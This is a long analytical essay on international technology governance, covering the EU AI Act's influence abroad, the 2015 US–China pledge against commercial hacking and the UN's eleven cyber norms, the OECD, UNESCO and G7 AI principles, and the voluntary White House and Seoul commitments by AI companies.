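In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would have a Brussels effect on both companies and other countries' laws. They thought the effect on companies was especially likely for high-risk systems made by large American technology firms. They wrote before ChatGPT was released, about a draft of the Act that focused on high-risk uses.

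Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, instead expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation. They argue that too much is at stake in AI for other countries to let the EU or the United States write the rules. They say companies can comply with a country's law, leave its market, or evade the law by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers in that country. Google, for instance, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more permissive, and let Europeans search the results. The AI Act tries to prevent a similar move by expecting any company that sells a model in the EU to follow a policy based on EU copyright law, wherever the model was trained.

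Some governments adopted laws similar to the EU AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. It borrowed much of the EU's structure, but its maximum fine is less than €20,000, far below the EU's. Vietnam passed an AI law with risk categories in December 2025.

Colorado has repealed its 2024 law on high-risk AI, the most closely watched American imitation of the EU AI Act, and replaced it with a narrower one that avoids the term "high-risk" and does not mention discrimination. Chee (2026) says in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* that observers saw this as a response to industry complaints and to a federal order threatening to withhold money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Governments have copied the Act, but the largest AI powers have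 not. The United States still has no comprehensive national law, and China uses a series of separate regulations. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors.

The effect on companies is harder to judge. It could be stronger for models than for websites, because training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive. If OpenAI improves its security or tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the AI Office, users in Brazil get the same model. But several signatories of the code had published safety policies before they signed, so the Act may not be the reason they have similar policies today.

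Companies can still withhold finished products from Europe, and often have. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU nearly three months after its American launch in December 2024. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU until April 2025 and blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Meta postponed its AI assistant in 2024 after the Irish data protection regulator intervened. These delays all began before the AI Act's duties for models took effect, so other European laws are the more likely cause, although the companies may also have been preparing for the Act.

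Meta went further with some of its open-weight Llama models, whose licences deny rights to people and companies based in the EU. The exclusion is only a legal one, since the files are easy to copy. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that ignores such an exclusion and builds a European product on the model can take on the duties of the model's provider. A European start-up could then have to document training that it did not carry out and cannot inspect.

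The EU weakened the case for copying the Act by delaying its high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, when the technical standards companies needed were not ready and European businesses were complaining about costs. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against reading the amendment as a general pause, and the EU began enforcing the rules for models on schedule. But governments that want to copy the high-risk rules cannot yet see how they work in practice, and nobody can properly test Siegmann and Anderljung's main prediction about American companies before December 2027.

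## Promises between states: the 2015 US–China pledge on commercial hacking and the UN cyber norms

No regulator can fine a foreign government for hacking, so governments have mostly tried to restrain each other's hackers through non-binding promises. The American and Chinese presidents made one such pledge in September 2015. It is unusually easy to study because a security company had records of Chinese intrusions covering more than two years before the pledge and eight months after.

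### What Obama and Xi agreed

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the pledge on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give its companies or industries a competitive advantage. The two sides also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, hold high-level talks twice a year and set up a hotline.

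The pledge left out most of what government hackers do, including spying for military or political purposes. A few months earlier, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the personal records of about 22 million people from its personnel office, and American officials linked the theft to China. The pledge would not have covered that theft, because the hackers were apparently gathering intelligence rather than helping a company.

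The pledge also did not cover private hackers whom a government did not knowingly support. Obama accepted that Xi could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, according to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). The two leaders announced no inspections and no penalty for breaking the pledge. Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and kept open the option of sanctions against hackers.

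Obama said the United States did not hack companies for commercial gain, so by his account only China had to give anything up. That makes the pledge a harder test of a non-binding norm than an agreement to share warnings, which would benefit both sides. Britain obtained a similar promise from Xi in October, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed nearly the same text in November.

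### What FireEye counted

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, examines 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It covers February 2013 to May 2016 and draws on investigations of break-ins, networks that FireEye monitored for customers, and data from its security products. FireEye counted an intrusion only when someone entered a victim's network from outside. It found 262 intrusions, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

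The report shows the monthly totals only as a graph, but FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives figures for two months. The table lists these alongside the main political events.

| Date | Event | Intrusions in FireEye's data |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | Xi describes plans for an anti-corruption campaign | |
| February 2013 | A security company that FireEye later bought exposes a Chinese military hacking unit | Monthly series begins |
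| April 2014 | | More than 70 |
| May 2014 | US charges five Chinese officers with commercial hacking | |
| Mid-2014 | | Sustained fall begins |
| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions for serious hacking | |
| August–September 2015 | Newspapers report planned sanctions on Chinese companies | Further drop before Xi's visit |
| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the pledge | |
| 31 December 2015 | China reorganises its military cyber units | |
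| May 2016 | | Fewer than five |

On average, between six and seven of the 262 intrusions began each month, so the graph seems to count a long intrusion in every month it lasted. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% in two years and reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word. But the fall began more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it.

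FireEye's data have other limits as a measure of compliance. The company counted intrusions into government networks as well as businesses, and the pledge allowed much of that spying. It also published no separate monthly figures for the United States, which could have shown whether intrusions fell further there than in countries without a pledge. The intrusions it could see depended on who its customers were, although it considered its data reasonably representative.

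Another objection, from the blog emptywheel, was that the recent figures might rise as companies found old break-ins and called FireEye. Intruders often stayed hidden for months, so the total for May 2016 was probably too low. The objection is weaker for the decline in 2014 and early 2015, because victims of those break-ins had had at least a year to notice them.

FireEye had little commercial reason to invent a decline in Chinese hacking, because it made money from responding to break-ins. In 2016 it cut jobs and lowered its annual revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

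### Why the intrusions fell

American pressure would explain the timing of the decline well. Prosecutors charged the five Chinese officers weeks before it began, and the first reports of planned sanctions came shortly before the further drop in 2015. The officers were unlikely to face an American court, but sanctions could have stopped Chinese companies from doing business with the United States. FireEye suspected that China had also wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

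China also had domestic reasons to curb hacking. Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. Such misuse probably included some freelance theft. The anti-corruption campaign started early enough that it could have contributed to the fall in hacking, but the main military reorganisation came 18 months too late to have started it.

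Some hackers may have become harder to detect. FireEye describes one group that replaced many of its tools after a public report exposed one of them, and added features to avoid detection. Another stopped breaking into American organisations but kept using American servers while it attacked targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. But other groups changed nothing, and FireEye found no sign of a coordinated shift in methods.

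FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, attributed the decline in intrusions to several causes together, including the threat of sanctions, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. That seems right, and the effects of the pledge and the threat are hard to separate because China made the pledge soon after the threat. At most, the pledge probably helped keep intrusions low for a time after they had already fallen.

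### Renewed theft

Chinese groups never completely stopped hacking foreign companies. FireEye saw 13 of them break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. Such software has military and commercial uses, so even a confirmed theft might not have proved a breach of the pledge. A senior American official told reporters that the government was not yet ready to say China was fully complying.

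Later American findings were much less favourable. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three men from a security firm in Guangzhou with hacking several companies. They said one had stolen trade secrets from Trimble, an American maker of navigation equipment, in January 2016, less than four months after the pledge. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government in the charges, but in March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still conducting and supporting commercial hacking.

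The clearest accusation came in December 2018, when the United States charged two members of a group known as APT10 and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said their hacking violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the charges, which have not gone to trial.

APT10 broke into companies that manage other firms' computers, which gave it a way into the networks of many clients at once. The number of break-ins can therefore fall even if the amount stolen does not, so concealment and better methods may explain more of the decline FireEye reported than the company could see in 2016. FireEye's data end too early to show how far intrusions rose again.

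### Eleven norms for every state

The pledge covered two governments, but the United Nations was also working on norms for all governments. In June 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. UN members later agreed by consensus that the experts' reports should guide them. The table summarises the norms listed in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015).

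| Norm | What a state should do |
|---|---|
| a | Cooperate to make networks more stable and secure |
| b | Consider all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker |
| c | Not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts |
| d | Exchange information and help to prosecute criminal and terrorist uses of technology |
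| e | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| f | Not intentionally damage or disrupt critical infrastructure, contrary to international law |
| g | Protect its own critical infrastructure |
| h | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's infrastructure is under attack |
| i | Help to keep supply chains secure and to stop malicious tools from spreading |
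| j | Encourage responsible reporting of software flaws and share remedies |
| k | Not harm another state's cyber emergency teams, or use its own for attacks |

None of the eleven UN norms explicitly forbids stealing trade secrets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* says the United States had wanted the norms on infrastructure, requests for help and computer emergency response teams, and describes much of the rest of the UN document as recycled.

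The infrastructure norm (f) applies to attacks on facilities such as power stations and hospitals only if those attacks already violate international law. States disagree about what that law requires online, and only 37 had published a position on it by October 2026 (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). Each state also decides which of its infrastructure is critical. The norm does not clearly cover a hacker who has gained access to a power grid but has not yet disrupted it.

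The territory norm (c) matters most for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. A government that lets a gang operate from its territory may be breaking the norm without hacking anyone, but only if the attacks count as internationally wrongful and the government knows about the gang. Governments can also use such groups to deny their own involvement. At a UN meeting in July 2026, states described growing use of proxies for this purpose, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. AI agents that act without instructions would make it even harder to prove what a government knew.

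The norm on emergency response teams (k) is clearer. These teams help victims contain attacks and restore their systems. Under the norm, a state should not attack other countries' teams or use its own as cover for hacking. Other countries would stop trusting a team with information if it were used this way. Most governments benefit from this arrangement, so they give up less by following this norm than by following the infrastructure norm.

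### Who checks

The 2015 report says that norms let the international community "assess the activities and intentions of States", but the UN has no inspectors for this and no procedure for ruling that a state broke a norm. Governments make their own accusations and can choose whether to report on their own progress.

A working group open to all UN members discussed the norms from 2021 to 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirms all eleven norms but leaves a voluntary checklist of practical steps for following them unfinished, although the checklist had broad support. Western states wanted to concentrate next on carrying out the existing norms, while another group wanted to keep working on new ones, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

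A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the working group and held its first full session in July 2026. Russia called for legally binding agreements at the session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The Mechanism decides by consensus, so an accused state could block any finding against itself. A conference every five years will review how the Mechanism works, not whether states keep the norms.

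Outside experts could do some of the checking, but governments have kept many of them out. States blocked 50 of the first 92 organisations that applied to take part, and a single unexplained objection was enough to exclude an applicant, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The Mechanism's two specialist groups, which may be more open to outsiders, are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. They could help countries that want to follow the norms but lack the staff or skills, which is more realistic than judging countries that don't want to follow them.

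### Operations that governments say broke the norms

About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled satellite modems across Europe. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, but the attack also cut remote monitoring of some 5,800 German wind turbines. The EU blamed Russia and said such behaviour went against what all UN members, including Russia, expected of each other. It is less certain whether the attack broke the infrastructure norm, because the law of war permits some attacks on military communications.

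The norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public better fits a case from Albania, where hackers took many of the government's online services offline in July 2022. Albania blamed Iran, which denied responsibility, and broke off diplomatic relations. The United States cited the norm and imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry.

In May 2025 the Czech government accused a Chinese state-linked group of spying on an unclassified foreign ministry network since 2022. It said the ministry was critical infrastructure and the campaign broke the UN norms. China denied the accusation. The infrastructure norm concerns damage and disruption, however, and the Czech complaint was about espionage. If governments treat every intrusion as a breach, the norm will forbid espionage, which most large states carry out.

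### Whether a broken norm still matters

Obama argued in 2015 that with shared rules, countries would know what was expected of them and could hold each other accountable. On this view, a norm can be useful even when a state breaks it. Albania could accuse Iran of breaking a standard that Iran had accepted as a UN member, as well as of harming Albania. Allies could then cite the same standard when they assigned blame and imposed sanctions. Accused governments usually deny the facts and seldom claim a right to attack civilian infrastructure, which suggests the norm has some standing.

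The main objection is that the consequences have usually been small. The EU created a special sanctions regime for cyberattacks in 2019, and by May 2025 it covered only 17 people and four organisations. It freezes their assets in Europe and bans them from travelling there, which has little effect on an intelligence officer who has no assets in Europe and no plans to visit. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, adds that technology and rivalry between the great powers have outpaced efforts to develop norms.

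The United States penalized China much more heavily in 2018, when it put tariffs on Chinese goods partly because of commercial hacking. But the tariffs were also a response to complaints about forced technology transfer and investment, and Washington could have imposed them without the 2015 pledge. The EU's sanctions do not legally depend on the UN norms either. The norms make it easier for governments to justify a joint response, but governments still have to be willing to accept the consequences. In 2015 the United States seemed ready to put sanctions on Chinese companies despite the damage to trade, and few of its later responses to hacking have carried as serious a threat.

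## International AI principles: the OECD, UNESCO and the G7

International principles for AI are mostly about how companies build and use the technology, whereas the UN's cyber norms are about what governments do to each other. A government that accepts the AI principles therefore still has to get companies to follow them. In May 2019, the OECD adopted the first set agreed between governments. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own in November 2021. The G7, a group of large, rich democracies, published a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. None of the three documents is legally binding.

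| | OECD AI Principles | UNESCO Recommendation | G7 Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by | 46 countries by December 2023 | 193 member states | The G7 governments and the EU |
| Addressed to | Governments and anyone who develops or runs AI | Mainly governments, with guidance for everyone else | Organisations developing the most advanced AI |
| Content | Five principles, five policy recommendations | Ten principles, eleven policy areas | Eleven actions |
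| Follow-up | Surveys of governments and a periodic report | Assessments of countries and of AI projects | Voluntary company reports since 2025 |

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles, which concern inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and accountability. Governments also agreed to measures they mostly already wanted, such as investing in research. The OECD calls its recommendations a "political commitment" and expects countries to do their best to carry them out. In 2024, after generative AI had spread, governments revised the text to cover disinformation and misuse. They also added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

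UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers more subjects, including gender, culture and the environment. It asks states to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures they need. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. UNESCO's principles are mostly as broad as the OECD's, but its members also agreed, more specifically, that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

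The Hiroshima code is named after the Japanese city that hosted the 2023 G7 summit. Among other things, it asks developers to test advanced systems before release, publish their capabilities and limits, protect them from theft and work on ways to label AI-generated content.

### Following transparency from a principle to a fine

Suppose a woman in Vienna asks a bank's chatbot about a loan, and another AI system then rejects her application. Under the OECD's transparency principle, the bank should tell her that the chatbot is an AI, explain in plain language what led to the refusal and give her enough information to challenge it.

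The wording gives the bank a lot of discretion. In 2019 the principle called for plain information about the factors and logic behind a decision, so that people harmed by it could challenge it. The 2024 version added the sources of the data and the system's capabilities and limits, but it calls for the plain explanation only "where feasible and useful". If the bank replied that explaining its model was not feasible, no court or regulator could enforce the principle against it.

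EU law gives her more, because the AI Act now requires companies that make chatbots to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The maximum fine for breaking this rule is the same as for breaking the Act's rules for models. EU lawmakers had to settle who must comply, from when, with what exceptions and at what cost, all of which the OECD had left open.

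The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the credit company had to explain clearly how it had used the customer's data to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

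| What the OECD asks for | Closest EU rule | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Make people aware that they are dealing with an AI | AI Act: design chatbots so that users know | OECD |
| Explain the factors or logic behind a decision | GDPR: information about the logic of certain automated decisions | EU |
| Let people challenge the result | GDPR: right to contest certain automated decisions | EU |

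The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, three years before the OECD agreed on its AI principles. The idea behind the chatbot rule is also older than the principles. In 2018 California made it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The OECD (2024), in a report on how countries have implemented its principles, includes the GDPR and a French law of 2016 among its examples for transparency. Both laws are consistent with the transparency principle, but they can't have resulted from it because they were passed first.

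### A shared definition and different duties

The OECD's definition of an AI system is much better evidence of influence. Since November 2023 it has covered any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI both adopted it.

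The OECD definition's effect on the EU is easy to trace because the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, defined AI differently, with a list of programming techniques. The EU probably influenced the OECD too. Most EU countries belong to the OECD, and when the OECD revised its definition, it replaced "real" with "physical" partly to align it with other international processes.

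A common definition lets a company that sells hiring software in several countries apply roughly the same test everywhere to decide whether the software counts as AI. But the definition doesn't determine what the company then has to do.

Governments differ widely in how they turn the OECD's AI principles into rules. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The Anatomy of AI Rules*, compared 11 sets of AI rules from seven jurisdictions for Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. They divided the five principles into 74 possible requirements. Governments gave the principles different priority and used different requirements to implement the same one. Even when two governments chose the same requirement, the details differed enough to make it harder for one system to satisfy both.

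The OECD's examples of transparency have little in common. Japan requires large online platforms to be open with the businesses that use them. Ontario requires employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring, while Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the algorithms their city governments use. A company could comply fully with the Ontario law without learning what Japan requires.

Counts of laws and policies can also exaggerate how much has changed. Sloane and Wüllhorst, in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, examined 129 AI regulations in Europe, the United States and Canada, including some that no legislature had enacted. By January 2024 the OECD's database held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Many of these fund research or training, which governments would have had good reason to support without any international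 principles.

Some governments say they used the principles. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on them for their national AI strategies, and the British and Israeli governments' principles for AI reflect them. Most of these are policies that impose no legal duties on companies. Some governments also told the OECD that they had trouble turning such general principles into practical measures.

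Accepting the principles also does not commit a country to passing a law. In July 2026, Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026) counted four jurisdictions that relied only on voluntary schemes, including Singapore, which has accepted the OECD principles.

### Company reports and country assessments

The OECD opened the reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code in February 2025. Organisations answer the same questions about how they assess risks, secure their systems and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese technology companies. In an analysis later that year, the OECD found that large technology companies tended to describe more advanced ways of assessing risk than smaller organisations did, and that labelling was generally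 at an early stage.

The organisations describe their own practices, so the reports are better evidence of policies than of conduct. As with the EU's code, the largest American developers already had safety policies. A better measure of the reports' effect would be whether companies that had published little before 2025 changed how they tested their systems once they had to describe the tests in public. The common questions still make it easier to compare companies and notice vague answers.

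UNESCO has two tools to follow up its Recommendation. A readiness assessment examines whether a country has the laws, institutions and skills to manage AI, and an ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI project. UNESCO says the tools are meant to "ensure real change on the ground" and that other international instruments lack such monitoring. This claim is a little unfair to the OECD, which must also report regularly on its principles, though it relies heavily on information from governments.

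Chile was one of the first countries to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment. In May 2024 its government updated its national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI, and UNESCO presented both as following its Recommendation. However, the bill sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. The assessment may have helped put legislation on the agenda, but Chile seems to have taken much of the bill's structure from Europe.

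### Whether a code of ethics changes programmers' decisions

Principles could also work without a law if engineers took them seriously. The best-known test of this used an older and more detailed document, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

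Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was built on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted on an online forum. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

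Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected official tests and hid how much diesel cars polluted. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. With groups of that size, the experiment would have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points on a dilemma roughly half the time. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the ACM code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Some dilemmas left hardly any room for improvement. For instance, only one of the 63 students said they would copy company data onto a personal drive to work at home.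 Participants also reported only what they would do, and they may act differently when a manager is waiting for the software.

McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of their own experiment. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the experiment to support doubts about governing AI through ethics, but a single small study of a professional code can't show that AI principles have no effect.

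News stories may influence programmers more than codes of ethics do. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. However, the researchers did not choose which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

Enforcement probably matters too. *Good apples in good barrels* cites meta-analytic findings that strongly enforced codes reduce unethical behaviour, although the findings are based on few studies. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but that person can still work as a programmer.

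### The case against principles, and the replies

AI ethics had settled on principles similar to those of medical ethics, but the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that AI development lacks much of what makes them work in medicine, including professional enforcement. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, while a developer usually works for a company whose interests may conflict with those of its users. Medicine also has a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can stop a doctor from practising.

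Luke Munn, a media researcher, went further in 2022 and called AI ethics useless. Munn argued that people can interpret words such as "fairness" to suit themselves, that there are no penalties for breaking the principles, and that the principles have little influence in the industry and in university courses, which largely ignore ethics.

The complaint about vagueness has good support from people meant to use the principles. *AI Ethics* (2022) cites interviews with 21 practitioners that found existing principles too broad to give tangible guidance. Governments reported much the same problem to the OECD.

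Critics also suspect that companies and governments use principles to put off binding law. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines for AI. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the group, called the result "ethics washing". He complained, among other things, that the group had dropped its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as state scoring of citizens. Two years later, however, the Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, which bans such scoring.

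The guidelines therefore did not prevent a law, although one might have come sooner without them. The United States, by contrast, first endorsed international AI principles more than seven years ago and still has no general federal AI law. But Congress has not passed a general privacy law either, so the principles are unlikely to be the main reason.

Supporters reply that principles make later laws more compatible. Several governments told the OECD that its principles gave them a common basis for their policies and helped different countries' rules work together. The shared definition supports this view, but Giardini and Fritz's comparison suggests that the duties in these laws are not very compatible. They might be even less compatible without the principles, but there is no comparable set of laws written without them to test this.

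Another reply is that agreement has to start somewhere. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) describes principles as only one of several tools needed to govern AI. On this view, it is unreasonable to criticise them for not doing the job of regulators and professional bodies. The OECD's privacy guidelines also had most of their effect through later statutes. This defence is persuasive where a government later legislates, but it offers little to people in countries that still have only the principles.

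### How global the agreement is

Every major AI power has endorsed some version of these principles. China, India and Russia were not among the 46 countries that had accepted the OECD's text by December 2023, but they belong to UNESCO and to the G20, whose leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's text in June 2019. The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the organization adopted its Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

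The principles are also worded similarly almost everywhere. In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found transparency in 73 of them. No principle appeared in all 84, and the guidelines differed considerably in what the same term meant and who was expected to act on it. Most came from richer countries. UNESCO's members acknowledged in their Recommendation that low- and middle-income countries had been "underrepresented in the AI ethics debate".

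Governments give up little by repeating the principles. The G7's digital ministers reaffirmed the OECD's in 2023, according to the *Global AI Law Policy Tracker*. Their response to a statement that would require them to give something up is more revealing. China and Russia both adopted UNESCO's Recommendation, which rejects mass surveillance, yet both still monitor their populations on a very large scale. They can accept that provision because UNESCO has no power to rule that their monitoring is mass surveillance.

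The agreement extends to some practical rules. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU now requires them on deepfakes. Both want to help users recognise such content, but China also wants the authorities to be able to trace it, so it requires hidden labels that identify the service that produced it. Even so, a company that builds a labelling tool for one market can probably use much of it in the other.

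## Company pledges: the White House and Seoul commitments

In 2023 and 2024, several governments took a more direct route than the OECD and UNESCO by asking the companies that build AI models to make promises. The White House obtained eight promises from 16 companies. Britain and South Korea then persuaded 20 companies, 11 of them American, to accept a stricter set linked to a summit in Seoul. No court can enforce either set, but outside researchers have checked both against what the companies published.

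### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The commitments applied only to future models. For the first group, this meant models more powerful than any then on the market, and for the second, models more powerful than the company's own best model.

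The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from the outside. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

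| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models from theft | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
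| Study harm to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate the public | 35% |

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than 15 months before it.

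Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 23%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. That average includes full marks for Palantir, but the paper's summary counts Palantir among the zeros and gives an average of 17%. The high score for labelling was raised by the half of the companies that made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%, still the best result for any promise.

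A company may score zero on a pledge it has kept, because only the pledge to publish models' abilities and limits required public reports. For example, a company may protect its model weights well but say little about how, partly for security reasons. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each described some of their precautions, so other companies could probably disclose more.

Companies' own accounts are a poor substitute for outside checks. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not say whether they covered its AI systems. The vague wording of the promises makes such claims hard to refute. For example, the companies committed to "protecting children" without saying what they would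 protect them from or how anyone would know they had done it.

### Why the scores do not show that the pledge worked

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

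These two patterns largely overlap, because the July group consisted of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored only 36.7%, so signing early was evidently not enough for a high score. Membership may have helped a little, since the Forum publishes guidance on keeping such commitments. It also raised scores directly, because one question was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, but that question was worth only 3.3 percentage points, a tenth of the gap.

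A more likely explanation is that Forum members already differed from the other companies. They build the most powerful models, employ more safety researchers and publish longer technical reports. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway.

Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed. They recommend that companies report within about six months of making such commitments, partly to clarify what the companies did differently as a result.

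Some of the practices are more substantial than a published policy. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. The Forum's members also agreed to exchange warnings about threats, security flaws and dangerous abilities. In February 2026 the Forum said its members had exchanged such warnings, but it did not say which companies had shared what.

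### The Seoul promise

The Seoul commitments could be much more burdensome for a company than the White House ones. Sixteen companies accepted them on 21 May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies repeated most of the White House promises and agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

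A safety framework is a company's plan for dealing with dangerous abilities before its models have them. The company sets a threshold, such as the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that ability and specifies the safeguards it will need if a model reaches the threshold.

The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This promise is clearer than any of the eight made to the White House, and keeping it might require a company to abandon a model that was very expensive to train.

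The promise still leaves companies a lot of control. They choose their own thresholds, consulting governments "as appropriate", and decide whether a model has reached one. They may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. But the text contains no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful.

### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

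| Country | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024), Magic (July 2024), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (February 2025), Nvidia (by May 2025) | IBM, Inflection |
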